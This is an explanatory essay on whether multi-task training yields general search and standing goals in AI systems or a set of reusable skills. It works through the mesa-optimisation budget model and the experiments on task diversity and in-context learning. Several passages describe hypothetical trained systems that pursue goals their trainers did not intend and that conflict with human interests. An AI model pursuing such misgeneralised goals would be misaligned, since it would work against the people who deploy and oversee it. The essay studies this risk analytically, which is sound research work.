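# Whether training on many different tasks produces general goal pursuit or a collection of specialised heuristics

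## The argument and the terms it uses

AI developers now commonly train one system on many tasks. Chatbot developers mix conversation, mathematics, programming and office work. Researchers who work with games use software to generate new ones, as DeepMind (2021) did when it kept changing the mix of games its agents trained on. The resulting systems are broadly competent, but AI safety researchers disagree about what underlies that competence. Some expect that training on enough different tasks will give a system a general ability to work out how to reach goals, and eventually goals of its own. Others expect it to produce a large collection of learned skills with no single purpose behind them. Much of the dispute depends on what "goal" and "search" mean, and different writers use these words for different things.

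### What training produces

Engineers train these systems instead of writing out their behaviour by hand. They choose a score for how well a system does, and a learning algorithm adjusts the system's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, to improve that score. The result is a policy, the rule the system uses to turn observations into actions. The training distribution is the collection of tasks or data a system trains on and how often each occurs.

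A machine that Donald Michie and Roger Chambers built in 1961 to play tic-tac-toe (noughts and crosses) illustrates these terms. It consisted of 304 matchboxes, each of which stood for one layout of the board and held coloured beads, with a colour for each possible move. The operator found the box for the current layout, drew a bead at random and made the move that matched its colour. After a loss, the operator removed the beads drawn during the game, and after a win, the operator added more of the same colours. The beads are the parameters, winning and losing supply the score, and the whole set of boxes is the policy.

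Researchers test what a system has learned beyond its training material by giving it a held-out task, meaning one they kept out of training. How new the task is depends on what they kept out. *Thinking agents for zero-shot generalization to qualitatively novel tasks* (2025) proposes a strict version for game worlds with trees, tools, cows and zombies. Researchers withhold a certain combination of elements from training but let the agent meet each element on its own, so the test poses a new problem made up of familiar elements.

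### Fixed rules and search

A player can avoid ever losing at tic-tac-toe by following a short list of rules. The player completes a line if possible, otherwise blocks the opponent's line, otherwise creates or prevents a double threat, and otherwise takes the centre or a corner. Following these rules doesn't require thinking ahead. If training produced one of them, it would be a specialised heuristic, meaning a learned rule that gives good actions in one kind of situation without comparing alternatives. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) use tic-tac-toe as their example of a task where training doesn't need to produce anything more elaborate.

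A memorised list of turns, such as "left, left, right at the third opening", may be perfect for one maze but is useless in the next. A system can solve a maze it has never seen, even one with loops and a goal somewhere in the middle, by taking a plan of the maze, tracing possible routes on it, abandoning those that lead nowhere and following the one that reaches the goal. This is search, and it needs a world model, which is information inside a system that suffices to predict what its actions will lead to. Here the plan of the maze serves as the world model. A thermostat has no world model. *The Road to Wanting*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a thermostat whose thermometer has stuck at 67°F. It will keep running the heater because nothing in it predicted that the reading would rise.

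The researcher John Wentworth (posting as johnswentworth, 2022) defines general-purpose search in *What's General-Purpose Search* as a procedure that takes in any of a wide range of goals and returns a plan for reaching it. Its key property is that it can be retargeted, so the same procedure returns a different plan when given a different goal. Wentworth also warns against picturing search as producing one complete plan after another until a good one turns up. A*, a standard path-finding algorithm, finds a route from Los Angeles to Seattle by solving smaller problems, such as getting from Los Angeles to Sacramento, and it can use straight-line distance to the destination to choose which of them to work on.

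Straight-line distance is a rule of thumb, so a search can use heuristics too. The tic-tac-toe player's rule picks the move, whereas the rule in A* picks which possibility to examine next. The boundary is still not sharp. Oliver Sourbut objected in a comment on johnswentworth's post that the definition seems to include the standard formula for least-squares fitting, which gives the best answer to any number of fitting problems without considering alternatives. Anyone who looks for search inside a trained network has to decide whether a formula like that would count as search.

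Behaviour alone does not show whether a system searches for ways to reach a goal or relies on learned reactions. A goal-conditioned policy receives a goal as an input and acts to reach it. It might do so by searching, or by having learned a separate reaction to every pairing of goal and situation, and on familiar tasks the two could act identically. Hubinger and colleagues therefore treat search as a fact about a system's internal structure. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it does no searching itself; only its designer did. Animals raise the same difficulty. In 1915 the entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre reported that a digger wasp repeated the same inspection of its burrow forty times because he kept moving its prey, while a wasp from another colony dropped the routine after two or three rounds. Yudkowsky and Soares, who retell the story, allow that the second wasp may only have had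 one more if-then rule.

### The four steps

The argument that variety in training produces goal pursuit is often told in one breath. It has four steps:

1. Variety makes task-specific rules too costly. As tasks multiply, training can neither tune nor store a separate set of rules for each.
2. A general procedure replaces them and works out what to do in each task as it comes.
3. That procedure is a search for actions that reach a goal.
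4. The system thereby has a goal of its own, which it carries from task to task.

The first step of the argument depends on N, the number of training tasks that each need a different policy. Hubinger and colleagues point out that the learning algorithm can find good actions in advance, by tuning rules that must hold in any situation, or the trained system can find them on the spot, for the one situation it faces. Each added task leaves less advance tuning per task, while the work on the spot stays about the same. The paper turns this idea into a small model of a training budget divided among N tasks. Thane Ruthenis, also commenting on johnswentworth's post, described a stronger pressure towards finding actions on the spot. In a varied enough world, a system keeps meeting new circumstances for which it could never have memorised a correct response.

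The case for the second and third steps is largely that general solutions are more compact. Turn-by-turn directions through one long maze are longer than a program that finds a path through any maze. Hubinger and colleagues observe that a learning algorithm that favours short solutions might therefore produce the path-finding program even if training contained only that one maze. The saving grows when tasks are varied, and johnswentworth expects training to favour a few general pieces over many specialised ones. *The Road to Wanting* compares a driver who has memorised a route, with directions like "sharp left at the gas station", to one who has learned the street map and can plan a way between points that were never on any route. The second driver has a world model and a search over plans, which are the parts that carry over to a new errand.

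The fourth step requires a distinction between supplied goals and standing goals. A supplied goal is one given to the system for the task at hand, by instruction or encoding. A standing goal is one the system pursues across tasks, whether or not anyone has supplied it. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, calls it "an unfortunate accident of language" that one word covers both the constant drives of evolved creatures and the narrow targets that people give to software. Neither term implies feelings. A system can have a standing goal to a greater or lesser degree. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* describes a spectrum from a thermostat to a machine that would buy research and build mines to keep a room at 68 degrees.

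Soares (2023) makes the best case for the step in *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*. Long, difficult projects run into unforeseen obstacles. A system that switches to a new target at each obstacle will not finish, so the systems that finish will be those that keep returning to some target. Soares calls this wanting "in the behaviorist sense", and adds that the target need not be the one the trainers had in mind. For example, early humans pursued good meals and admiring friends, which happened to lead to many descendants, but birth control later let humans pursue the same things without having children.

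### Where the steps come apart

Each step can hold while the next one fails.

Plants live in widely varying conditions, and evolution cannot give them a tailored rule for every patch of ground and every season, so step 1 holds for them. But they did not evolve a general problem-solving procedure instead. Hubinger and colleagues use plants as their example of policies that stayed very simple because selection was spread over so many circumstances. When there is too much variety for good specialised rules to develop, the result can be a few crude ones.

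Step 2 can hold without step 3. For example, a walker who always keeps their right hand on the wall will reach the exit of any maze without loops, including new ones. The method is fully general within that class of mazes, yet the walker doesn't plan a route, predict anything or compare options. If the maze has loops and the goal is in the middle, the walker may circle forever. Varied training could well produce a similar heuristic that exploits a feature all the training tasks happen to share.

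A route planner illustrates the difference between step 3 and step 4. It searches for a route to any destination on the map and returns directions, but the user has to supply the destination. It does nothing without one, and planning a route doesn't make it prefer that destination afterwards. A commenter on Soares's post described the difference as one between "being able to pursue goals" and "having a goal".

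Soares's reasoning has an answer to this example, since a planner that only prints directions leaves the driver to deal with the closed bridge, while the systems he has in mind would do the driving. But a navigation unit that recalculates after every missed turn and roadblock keeps pursuing its destination only until it arrives. Hard tasks require persistence within the task, and it takes a further argument to show that this leads to a goal that outlasts the task. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge a related gap. They assume that search gives enough structure to expect a coherent objective and call the assumption reasonable, but they say in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for one. The outcome of the fourth step also need not be a single goal. Some writers fear what *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* describes as a tangle of strange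 drives.

The answer matters because a system with a lasting goal about outcomes behaves differently in new situations from one that applies learned skills. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent trained in mazes where every door is red. In a maze with blue doors and red objects, it might navigate badly, or it might navigate expertly to the red objects because its goal had always been to reach red things. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, worry about the second outcome, where a highly capable system enters situations its training never covered and pursues a goal that conflicts with human interests.

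### The rival account

On the rival account, broad competence comes from many reusable skills with no single objective behind them. A reusable skill is a learned competence that serves many tasks and can combine with others. The best-known proponent of a view of this kind is the engineer Eric Drexler, whose *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) presented general intelligence as a comprehensive collection of AI services. His essay *The Resource Frame* (2025, revised 2026) argues that training selects parameters for how well they perform tasks, so nothing in it favours a system's own persistence. He thinks training produces "responsive agency" by default, meaning intelligence that acts when someone gives it a task. He grants that systems can learn goal-directed behaviour from human writing or from reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, but denies that this behaviour organises everything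 else they do. He also argues that his opponents carry the heavier burden of proof, because they need dangerous agency to arise in every sufficiently capable system, while he needs only some designs that avoid it. That is a fair point about what engineers could build, but it leaves open what a single network tends to become when its developers train it on everything at once.

In that case the rival account has to dispute the first two steps, and it does so by counting skills instead of tasks. The skill count, K, is the number of distinct skills from which all the tasks can be built. Suppose a kitchen robot has ten skills, and every dish calls for three different ones in a particular order. That makes 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 dishes, so N is 720 while K is ten. If training had to teach each dish separately, it would create strong pressure toward some general procedure, but if it only has to teach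 ten skills, it may create hardly any. The robot still needs some way to choose and order three skills when it meets an unfamiliar dish. If it does this through a learned reaction to the dish's name, it contains no search. If it predicts how different sequences would turn out and picks the best, it is searching over skills instead of single movements.

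## How variety makes task-specific rules costly

The kitchen robot can cook 720 dishes with ten skills, so how much pressure variety puts on its training depends on whether the number of dishes or the number of skills matters. Hubinger and colleagues count tasks, which here are the dishes. Their model gives a clear reason to expect that task-specific rules will come to require too much training, and a small change to it shows when those rules might still require little.

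### A training budget

In this model, Hubinger and colleagues measure both training and search in bits. Each bit halves the set of remaining possibilities, so picking the best of 1,024 candidate moves takes ten bits. Training narrows an enormous range of possible policies in the same way, and because few of them do well at a hard task, finding one that does takes many bits. They suppose that any given level of performance requires some minimum number of bits, which can come from training beforehand or from search during the task.

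Say that training has P bits to spend, where P grows roughly in line with the number of training steps. There are N tasks, and each one needs a completely different policy. Building a search that contributes x bits whenever it runs costs f(x) bits. The rest of the budget goes into tuning, and the N tasks have to share it. They don't have to share the search, which runs afresh on each task and can put all its effort into that one. Each task therefore gets a total of

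(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits, and the paper assumes that training will arrive at the x that makes this total as large as possible.

The paper gives no values for the formula, but made-up ones show how it behaves. Suppose the budget P is 10,000 bits and each bit of search takes 100 bits to build, so that f(x) = 100x. With ten tasks, using the whole budget for tuning gives each task 1,000 bits, while using it all for search gives each task 100. With 1,000 tasks, tuning gives each task only ten bits, and search still gives 100. Search becomes the better choice above 100 tasks. At exactly 100, the two are equal, because the 100 bits needed for one more bit of search could instead give every task one more bit of tuning.

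The switch is abrupt only because every bit of search takes the same amount of the budget to build. If later bits take more than earlier ones, search grows gradually as N increases. With f(x) = x², the next bit takes about 2x, and it is worth building while that is less than N. The best x is therefore N/2, until the budget runs out at x = 100.

| Tasks (N) | Bits per task, tuning only | Bits per task, search only | Best mix when f(x) = x² |
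|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 100 | 997.5 from tuning, 5 from search |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 75 from tuning, 50 from search |
| 200 | 50 | 100 | 0 from tuning, 100 from search |
| 1,000 | 10 | 100 | 0 from tuning, 100 from search |

In both versions, a bit of search is worth having if it takes fewer than N bits to build, because it replaces one bit of tuning on each of N tasks. This threshold doesn't depend on the budget, P. If every bit of search takes 100 bits to build, the switch comes at 100 tasks whether P is 10,000 or ten million. The total for each task also falls as tasks are added, from about 1,000 bits to 100. In this model, then, variety makes tuned rules worse until search is the better option, without making the system better at any one task.

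### What a search costs to build

Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model and note that x must have a maximum, because a trained system has limited computing power when it runs. Suppose that maximum is 40 bits. With 1,000 tasks and the original budget, the search uses 4,000 bits and leaves 6,000 for tuning, or six per task, so each task gets 46 bits in total. If each task needs 80 bits, the system will be bad at all of them.

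If the developers train for a hundred times as long, P rises to a million. The search still supplies its maximum of 40 bits, but tuning now supplies 996. So although more tasks push the system towards search, more training on the same tasks pushes it back towards tuned rules once the search has reached its limit. This fits the paper's remark that developers use far more computing power to train most systems than to run them, which favours a network of well-tuned heuristics. Hubinger and colleagues saw chess, Go and shogi as exceptions. The best programs they knew of for those games in 2019 relied on a search that engineers had built in by hand.

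A system that got 100 bits of search by examining candidates one at a time would have to examine about 10³⁰ of them. *Searching for Search*, a 2022 post about what search might look like inside a neural network, points out that simplifying the problem first can quickly supply many bits. Chess masters remember positions from real games well because they see groups of pieces as single units. They lose this advantage when the pieces are placed at random, so what they have learned is specific to how chess games tend to go.

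This casts doubt on another assumption, that f doesn't depend on N. The paper argues that a search is a general procedure that looks much the same in any environment, though it concedes that the optimisation needed to build one won't be completely independent of N. A route planner can use the same procedure in a new city, but it still needs a new map. Suppose each extra task adds half a bit to the optimisation needed for each bit of search, making the total 100 + N/2 bits. Search then overtakes tuning at 200 tasks instead of 100. At 1,000 tasks, search gives about 17 bits per task and tuning gives ten, a much smaller lead than when search gave 100. If each task added a whole bit, search would never be worth building.

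How much a new task adds depends on how it differs from the old ones. johnswentworth observes that heuristics tend to depend much more on the environment than on the goal. For example, someone with a crowded calendar should start planning any trip to a shop, cinema or meeting by looking for a free slot, but this habit is of little use to someone with plenty of time. A thousand errands in one city can share a map and most of the tricks for using it, so the model's assumption is nearly right for them, but it is a poor fit for a thousand games with different rules.

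*Agency As a Natural Abstraction* argues that the second kind of variety also eventually leads to search. A system that needs many different models of its surroundings can save effort by learning how to build and use models in general, instead of learning each one separately. The essay argues that this general ability must include the notion of pursuing a goal. This could save effort overall, but the essay doesn't estimate how much of the system's budget the general ability would use, and learning to model arbitrary surroundings would presumably use a lot.

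The number of bits that search requires also matters for the paper's comparison with evolution, in which variety kept the policies of plants very simple. Animals with nervous systems can respond to their surroundings in more complicated ways, and humans can find good policies in places that none of their ancestors ever saw. However, plants and animals have lived in much the same varied world, so the number of tasks can't be the whole reason that only animals evolved brains. If the first useful amount of search takes 12,000 bits and only 10,000 are available, no amount of variety will produce it. Hubinger and colleagues offer the comparison as an evocative analogy and don't expect it to survive close scrutiny.

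Training may not find a search procedure even when one fits within the budget. In the formula, training jumps straight to the best x, but real training makes small adjustments and keeps the ones that help. A network that can generate possible moves but can't yet compare them may play no better than one that can do neither. In that case, training won't favour this step towards a full search, even if the full search would be the best use of the budget.

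### Counting skills instead of tasks

The argument depends mostly on the assumption that every task needs a completely distinct policy. Hubinger and colleagues admit that N, the number of tasks, is somewhat vague, because an environment can be divided into tasks at different levels. A thousand kitchens with the same appliances in different places are a thousand tasks for a robot that has to memorise each layout, but closer to one task for a robot that has learned to look around for the fridge.

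If tasks share skills, training can tune each skill once and use it in many tasks. The tuning budget should then be divided by K, the number of skills, so the formula becomes (P − f(x)) / K + x. Hubinger and colleagues don't make this change, so what follows extends their model. For simplicity, it assumes that combining skills uses none of the tuning budget.

With a budget of 10,000 bits and 20 skills, tuning gives each skill 500 bits, whether the skills cover 100 tasks or 100,000. If each bit of search uses 100 bits of the budget, search isn't worth building until there are more than 100 skills. Extra tasks therefore favour search only if they require new skills, as some usually will. If one task in fifty required a new skill, search would become worth building at 5,000 tasks instead of 100. Variety would still push towards search, but much more slowly than in the original model.

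*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) gives some evidence that models have more trouble with new skills than with new problem structures. Models trained on combined tasks still did well when researchers changed the structure of familiar problems. The training helped only modestly with tasks that required unfamiliar skills, such as calculating in several dimensions or turning a story into a formal problem.

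Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure*, measured how many training tasks a system needs when all the tasks draw on the same parts. Each task had a hidden set of positions in a row of 15 binary digits, and the system had to determine whether the number of ones in those positions was odd. It had to infer the positions from solved examples. There are about 500 such tasks with sets of three positions and about 6,500 with sets of seven, but each step is a choice among 15 digits in both cases. For either set size, training on about 122 tasks was enough for more than 95% accuracy on held-out tasks.

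The result depended on letting the system write a running answer after each position. In a smaller version, with ten digits and sets of two, systems that had to give the final answer in one go did only slightly better than chance, however many tasks they trained on. Without the intermediate steps, the tasks have no shared parts to practise, so every set of positions is a separate task, which is the situation Hubinger and colleagues assume.

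Another experiment by Abedsoltan and colleagues suggests that K can be larger than it looks. They used ten digits and sets of three, and left out of training every task in which the fifth digit came second in the set. The system scored 45.6% on those tasks, no better than guessing, even though it had been trained on the fifth digit in other places. When they instead left out every task that used the fourth and sixth digits together, it scored 96.2%. The system could handle a new pairing, but it seems to have learned to use each digit separately for each place in the sequence. If 20 skills counted separately in each of five places, K would be 100, the point at which search becomes worthwhile.

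### Choosing the right sequence

Combining skills also takes bits, and counting them restores some of the pressure towards search. If a task has five steps and each step could use any of 20 skills, there are 3.2 million possible sequences, so specifying the right one takes about 21.6 bits. Training could store the right sequence for every task, but for 1,000 tasks that would take 21,600 bits, more than twice the 10,000 available. A search that finds the sequence takes 2,160 bits by the earlier estimate. That leaves 7,840 for tuning, or 392 bits per skill instead of 500.

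As before, searching takes fewer resources than storing answers once there are more than 100 tasks. But search is now needed for much less. The kitchen robot needs it only to decide whether to chop an onion next, not to work out how to chop one.

It may not need a search even for that, because tasks often come with information about which skills they require. A robot with a recipe only needs to recognise the steps, which are already listed in order. Without a recipe, the robot might still be able to check after each step whether it chose correctly. It would then need at most 100 attempts, 20 for each of the five steps. If it learns nothing until someone tastes the finished dish, it could need millions, and being able to predict how a sequence will turn out becomes very useful. So the pressure towards search depends on how much information comes with the task, as well as on how many tasks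 there are.

Abedsoltan and colleagues consider tasks with T steps and D options at each step. They prove that a learning procedure exists which can identify the steps of a new task with at least 98% probability after training on D × ln(100DT) tasks, if the training tasks are chosen at random and each comes with unlimited examples. For five steps and 20 options, this is about 184 of the 3.2 million possible tasks. However, the procedure also needs demonstrations of the new task. It works out from them which operation belongs at each step, so it never has to invent a sequence itself.

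Even recognising the steps in a combined task can be hard for a model. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) finds that much of a model's success depends on whether it recognises that a task combines several skills and matches the right skill to each step. *Same Scene, Different Task* (2026) describes a similar problem in models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. These models can struggle with new combinations of skills they have already learned.

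*Compositional meta-learning through probabilistic task inference* (2025) compares two designs on this problem. The first was an ordinary recurrent network, which feeds its earlier results back into itself, and it received a label for each task. It did well on the training tasks but couldn't solve new ones without more training. The second had separate modules for different skills and a learned model of how tasks combine them, and it could work out a held-out task from a single episode. Its designers had given it the means to combine skills, and practice on several tasks hadn't produced an equivalent in the ordinary network. A system with the right skills may therefore still be unable to recombine them.

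### Short programs and limited computing power

The compression argument concerns how long a description a good policy needs, while the budget model concerns how much selection it needs. johnswentworth proposes a mechanism by which training would favour compact policies. If a policy needs only some of a network's parameters, the others can take any value without affecting what the network does. Many different settings therefore produce the same compact policy, which makes training more likely to find one of them. Search has a further advantage because large problems break down into smaller problems of the same kind. A planner that accepts any goal can call itself on the smaller problems, so one compact procedure can replace many.

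This argument works only if the tasks have something in common. As Hubinger and colleagues point out, chess has a vast number of positions but one kind of search can handle all of them, whereas a system that has to classify random noise has nothing to compress. But tasks with something in common may also share skills, and a policy made of, say, twenty skills and a way of combining them is compact too. A preference for short descriptions therefore makes a separate stored answer for every task less likely, but it doesn't determine whether the system will come to rely on search or on a small set of skills.

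Stored skills may not be enough in unfamiliar situations, as Thane Ruthenis argued in a comment that johnswentworth accepted as a good point the post had missed. Compactness only makes a general method more likely, but if failure in an unfamiliar situation is fatal, only systems that can work out a response will remain. Ruthenis suspects that human intelligence arose from an extreme form of this pressure, in which our ancestors had to cope with whole new environments.

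In the budget model, tuning for one task doesn't help with another that needs a completely different policy, but the search is still just as useful. However, training can only select for the ability to search if it keeps presenting new tasks. Ruthenis thinks it already does something similar, because developers avoid repeating training examples. But a new example is often another instance of an old task, and even a new task may need only familiar skills in a new order.

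Ivan Vendrov's *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*, published shortly before johnswentworth's post, objects to the compression argument. Gradient descent is the standard way of training neural networks, by making many small adjustments to their parameters. Vendrov argues that people associate search with simplicity because programmers like short programs, which save them time, and the shortest program for a problem is usually some kind of search. An extreme case is bogosort, which shuffles a list until it happens to be in order. It is probably the shortest sorting program, but it is far too slow for all but very short lists.

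A neural network has a fixed amount of computation for each output. Vendrov imagines a limit of 50 sequential steps, with a fixed amount of arithmetic per step and 100 kilobytes of working memory. Training favours the parameters that perform best within those limits, and steps used for search can't be used to run a better set of rules. Hubinger and colleagues had themselves expected a penalty on running time to favour heuristics worked out in advance during training.

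Vendrov also doubts that gradient descent selects for short descriptions, and thinks it selects for small parameter values instead. If large networks contained short programs, Vendrov argues, developers should be able to shrink GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, to a tenth or a hundredth of its size, but they could only roughly halve such models before performance dropped sharply. Lucius Bushnaq replied under johnswentworth's post that a network with half its parameters free to vary would already be quite compact, and that small values and short descriptions may be nearly the same thing.

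Later experiments support the idea that training penalises complexity. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on simple prediction problems. In one of them, the network sees a series of balls drawn from an urn and has to predict the next. It can compare the balls with the urns it saw in training, or it can count the balls of each type, which works for any urn. The networks behaved as if they were comparing when trained on few urns and counting when trained on many, a pattern that *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) also finds. Wurgaft and colleagues predicted this behaviour almost perfectly by assuming that training balances how well a strategy fits the data against how complex it is.

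Their results also match the budget model at intermediate numbers of urns, where networks that had learned to count switched to memorising if training continued. One would expect this if the general method had reached its limit and further training could only go into tuning. But counting balls involves no search, so although the experiments show variety replacing task-specific rules with a general procedure, they do not show whether that procedure would ever be a search.

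Vendrov allowed that search might still do better than heuristics where there are few regularities to exploit, as in randomised mazes. These mazes share no pattern of turns to learn, and tricks like keeping a hand on the wall help only to a limited extent. In the extended budget model, a small K no longer covers a large N. Vendrov found the human example less convincing, because the plan for a brain has to fit into a genome, which favours compact designs, whereas gradient descent sets every parameter directly. Vendrov also credited human success mainly to language and imitation, which let people pass on what they know. One commenter replied that people built steam engines without generations of breeding for better steam-engine builders, whereas a bundle of heuristics could have built them only through long trial and error.

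johnswentworth's main reply concerns the cost of search. Good heuristics can make a search fast, but if every kind of task needed its own, variety would make search expensive as well. The reply is that a system can generate heuristics by a general method. It can ignore some of a problem's constraints, solve the easier problem that remains, and use the solution as a guide to the full one. In a maze, for example, ignoring the walls leaves a straight line as the shortest route, which yields the straight-line distance that A* can use as a guide. The same method works on other problems, so the system doesn't need a separate stock of heuristics for each. If training can find such a method, search becomes affordable in just the conditions where tuned rules do worst.

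Vendrov called this a strong argument and now thought inner searches like A* were much more likely to emerge, despite the extra computing power they need. But Vendrov still thought the compression argument was wrong for current networks, and accepted the point about planners that use themselves on smaller problems only for recurrent networks. A transformer can't send a result back through the same parameters while producing a single output. As *Searching for Search* explains, if it needs a routine at several stages, it has to learn that routine separately in several parts of the network, which makes the search longer to describe and removes much of its advantage.

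The restriction is weaker for a transformer that writes out its reasoning, because it rereads each step and applies the same parameters again. Developers have increasingly trained language models to do this since 2022, which raises the maximum x and makes it easier for a model to reuse a single search routine. But written steps also help a model use stored skills. In the experiments with binary digits, they allowed a system to solve thousands of new tasks after practising on 122.

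## How many tasks it takes before a general procedure appears

Researchers have also trained networks on tasks without written steps, adding tasks until the networks stopped relying on what they had memorised. This took from about a hundred to tens of thousands of tasks, depending on the problem, the network and how long training lasted.

### Fitting a line from examples

The best-known of these experiments uses linear regression, which means fitting a straight-line relationship to noisy data. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), Raventós, Paul and colleagues trained transformers to do this from examples in the prompt. Each task was a hidden list of eight numbers, called weights. To make an example, the researchers drew eight random inputs, multiplied each by its weight, and added up the results plus some noise to get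 the answer. A prompt contained 16 examples of one task, and the network had to predict each answer from the examples before it. Researchers call this in-context learning because the network's parameters stay fixed while it makes these predictions.

The researchers chose a fixed set of tasks, up to about a million of them, and trained each network on its set with new inputs and new noise every time. Two procedures do well in this setting. One stores the weights of every training task, checks how well each stored list fits the examples in the prompt, and averages the lists, with much more influence for those that fit well. No procedure makes smaller errors on the training tasks. The other is ridge regression, a standard formula that estimates the weights directly from the examples:

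w = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

Here X contains the inputs, y contains the answers, σ² is the variance of the noise and I is the identity matrix. The σ² term pulls the estimate slightly towards zero, which reduces fitting to the noise. The formula does not depend on the training tasks and is the best possible method when any weights could come up.

The memorising procedure and ridge regression give very different answers on a new task. Suppose each task has only one weight, and the training tasks had weights of 1 and 3. A new task has a weight of 2.5, and its prompt shows that an input of 1 gives 2.5 and an input of 2 gives 5. The correct answer for an input of 4 is 10. If the noise variance is 0.25, the memorising procedure treats a weight of 3 as about 500 million times as likely as a weight of 1, so it predicts 12. Ridge regression estimates a weight of about 2.4 and predicts 9.5. Raventós and colleagues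 could therefore tell which procedure a network resembled by comparing its predictions with those of each procedure, without examining its parameters.

Networks trained on up to about 64 tasks behaved like the memorising procedure, doing very well on those tasks and badly on new ones. With more tasks, their behaviour moved gradually towards ridge regression, so the researchers looked for a threshold by giving the networks more training on the same tasks. With up to 16,384 tasks, the extra training helped the networks memorise, as one would expect. With 32,768 tasks, it instead made the network more like ridge regression, even though memorising would have given smaller training errors.

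The network's success on new tasks doesn't seem to come from a blurred memory of thousands of training tasks, which it might have formed if it couldn't store them all precisely. Raventós and colleagues blurred the stored tasks in the memorising procedure by whatever amount helped it most on new tasks, and the network still did better. They also tried tasks with 16 and 32 weights, and the threshold roughly doubled each time, to about 33,000 and then 66,000. The number of training tasks needed to give every possible task a close match grows exponentially with the number of weights, so the networks can't have relied on finding a similar task in memory.

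In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) had already found a comparable change with images. They made thousands of tasks from one collection of handwritten digits by randomly mixing the pixel values and shuffling the labels differently for each task. A network couldn't recognise an 8 by its shape in a new task, so it had to learn from labelled examples in the prompt. With few training tasks, the network memorised them all and the examples made no difference. With more, it used the examples to identify which training task it was facing, but still failed on new tasks. The examples helped with new tasks only when the network had trained on at least 8,192 tasks.

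These networks had learned a way of learning to classify images, and it worked to some extent on other collections. After 99 examples, a network that had trained only on digits could classify scrambled pictures of clothing correctly 62% of the time, compared with 51% for gradient descent on the same examples. On small colour photographs it was right only 19% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Kirsch and colleagues also trained a simpler kind of network that saw only one image at a time. Larger versions could store more tasks, but none did well on new ones. Variety had made memorising difficult for this network too, but without examples to learn from, it had no way of using a general method.

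### Why the general procedure can fade

Raventós and colleagues thought the gradual change would become an abrupt switch at the threshold if the network had unlimited practice on each task. Later research has shown that the procedure a network uses can also depend on when training stops.

In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) repeated the regression experiment with two-layer networks, whereas Raventós and colleagues had mostly used eight layers. By the end of training, networks trained on up to 128 tasks had memorised them, and networks trained on 362 or more behaved like ridge regression. This threshold is at least 45 times lower than the earlier one for tasks with the same number of weights, although the noise and other details differed. Networks trained on 16 to 128 tasks first moved towards ridge regression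 and got better at new tasks, then moved towards memorising and lost most of that ability. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* reproduces part of this pattern in a model simple enough to solve with equations. With 10 training tasks, errors on new tasks eventually rise as training continues, whereas with 100 they keep falling.

Wurgaft and colleagues found the same fading in linear regression as with balls and urns, and their balance between fit and complexity explains it. In their account, a network's preference for memorising depends on

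γ t^(1−α) ΔL − ΔC

where t is the number of training steps, ΔL is how much smaller the memorising procedure's errors are on the training tasks, and ΔC is a penalty for its greater complexity. They estimated complexity by running the code and data for each procedure through ordinary file-compression programs. The constants γ and α, and a third that sets the strength of the complexity penalty, come from fitting the formula to the networks' behaviour. When the result is negative the network behaves more like the general procedure, and when it is positive it behaves more like the memorising one.

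Early in training t is small, so the complexity penalty dominates and the general procedure appears first. Memorising fits the data better, and this advantage accumulates until memorising takes over. More tasks delay the switch because a longer list of tasks is more complex to store, and because the two procedures' predictions become more alike, which shrinks memorising's advantage in fit. If α were 0.5, for example, and doubling the number of tasks doubled ΔC and halved ΔL, the switch would take 16 times as long. Wurgaft and colleagues found that the time to the switch grew faster than the number of tasks.

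Carroll and colleagues tested a similar explanation with a different measure of complexity. They changed a trained network's parameters slightly at random and measured how much its errors grew, since errors should grow more when a solution depends on many precise values. By this measure, solutions that relied on memorising the tasks became more complex as the number of tasks increased, and they became more complex than ridge regression at around the number of tasks where the fading began. Their complexity stopped rising above 32 tasks, which the researchers hadn't expected. This may mean that the networks had memorised the tasks only approximately.

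Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, examined the networks' internals and found two thresholds with different causes. Their tasks were sequences of ten symbols. A hidden table set the probability that any symbol would follow any other, and the network had to predict the next symbol. It could memorise the tables and work out which one had produced the sequence, or it could count what had followed the current symbol earlier in the sequence, a procedure that works for any table. The researchers traced each procedure to its own set of connections. The memorising procedure builds a summary that identifies the table. When they replaced this summary with one from another sequence, the network predicted from that sequence's table.

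The first threshold, at about 94 tables, depended on which procedure the network learned faster. Memorising takes longer when there are more tables, while counting takes about the same time to learn however many there are. Whichever procedure becomes useful first gets most of the further training, and the other stops improving. Near the threshold, networks that differed only in their random starting values either learned to count early or did not learn to count during the experiment. When the researchers slowed down how fast the network learned to count, the threshold roughly doubled. When they gave the network the identity of the table, which made memorising easier, the threshold rose about tenfold.

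The second threshold, at about 7,000 tables, seems to be the limit of what the network can store. Between the two thresholds, a network first learns to count, then reverts to memorising if training goes on long enough. Above the second, it should keep counting indefinitely. Since no training run can confirm this, Gibson and colleagues estimated the threshold by extrapolating from how long the counting lasted with fewer tables. Another method, based on the share of tables the network had memorised, put the limit nearer 5,000.

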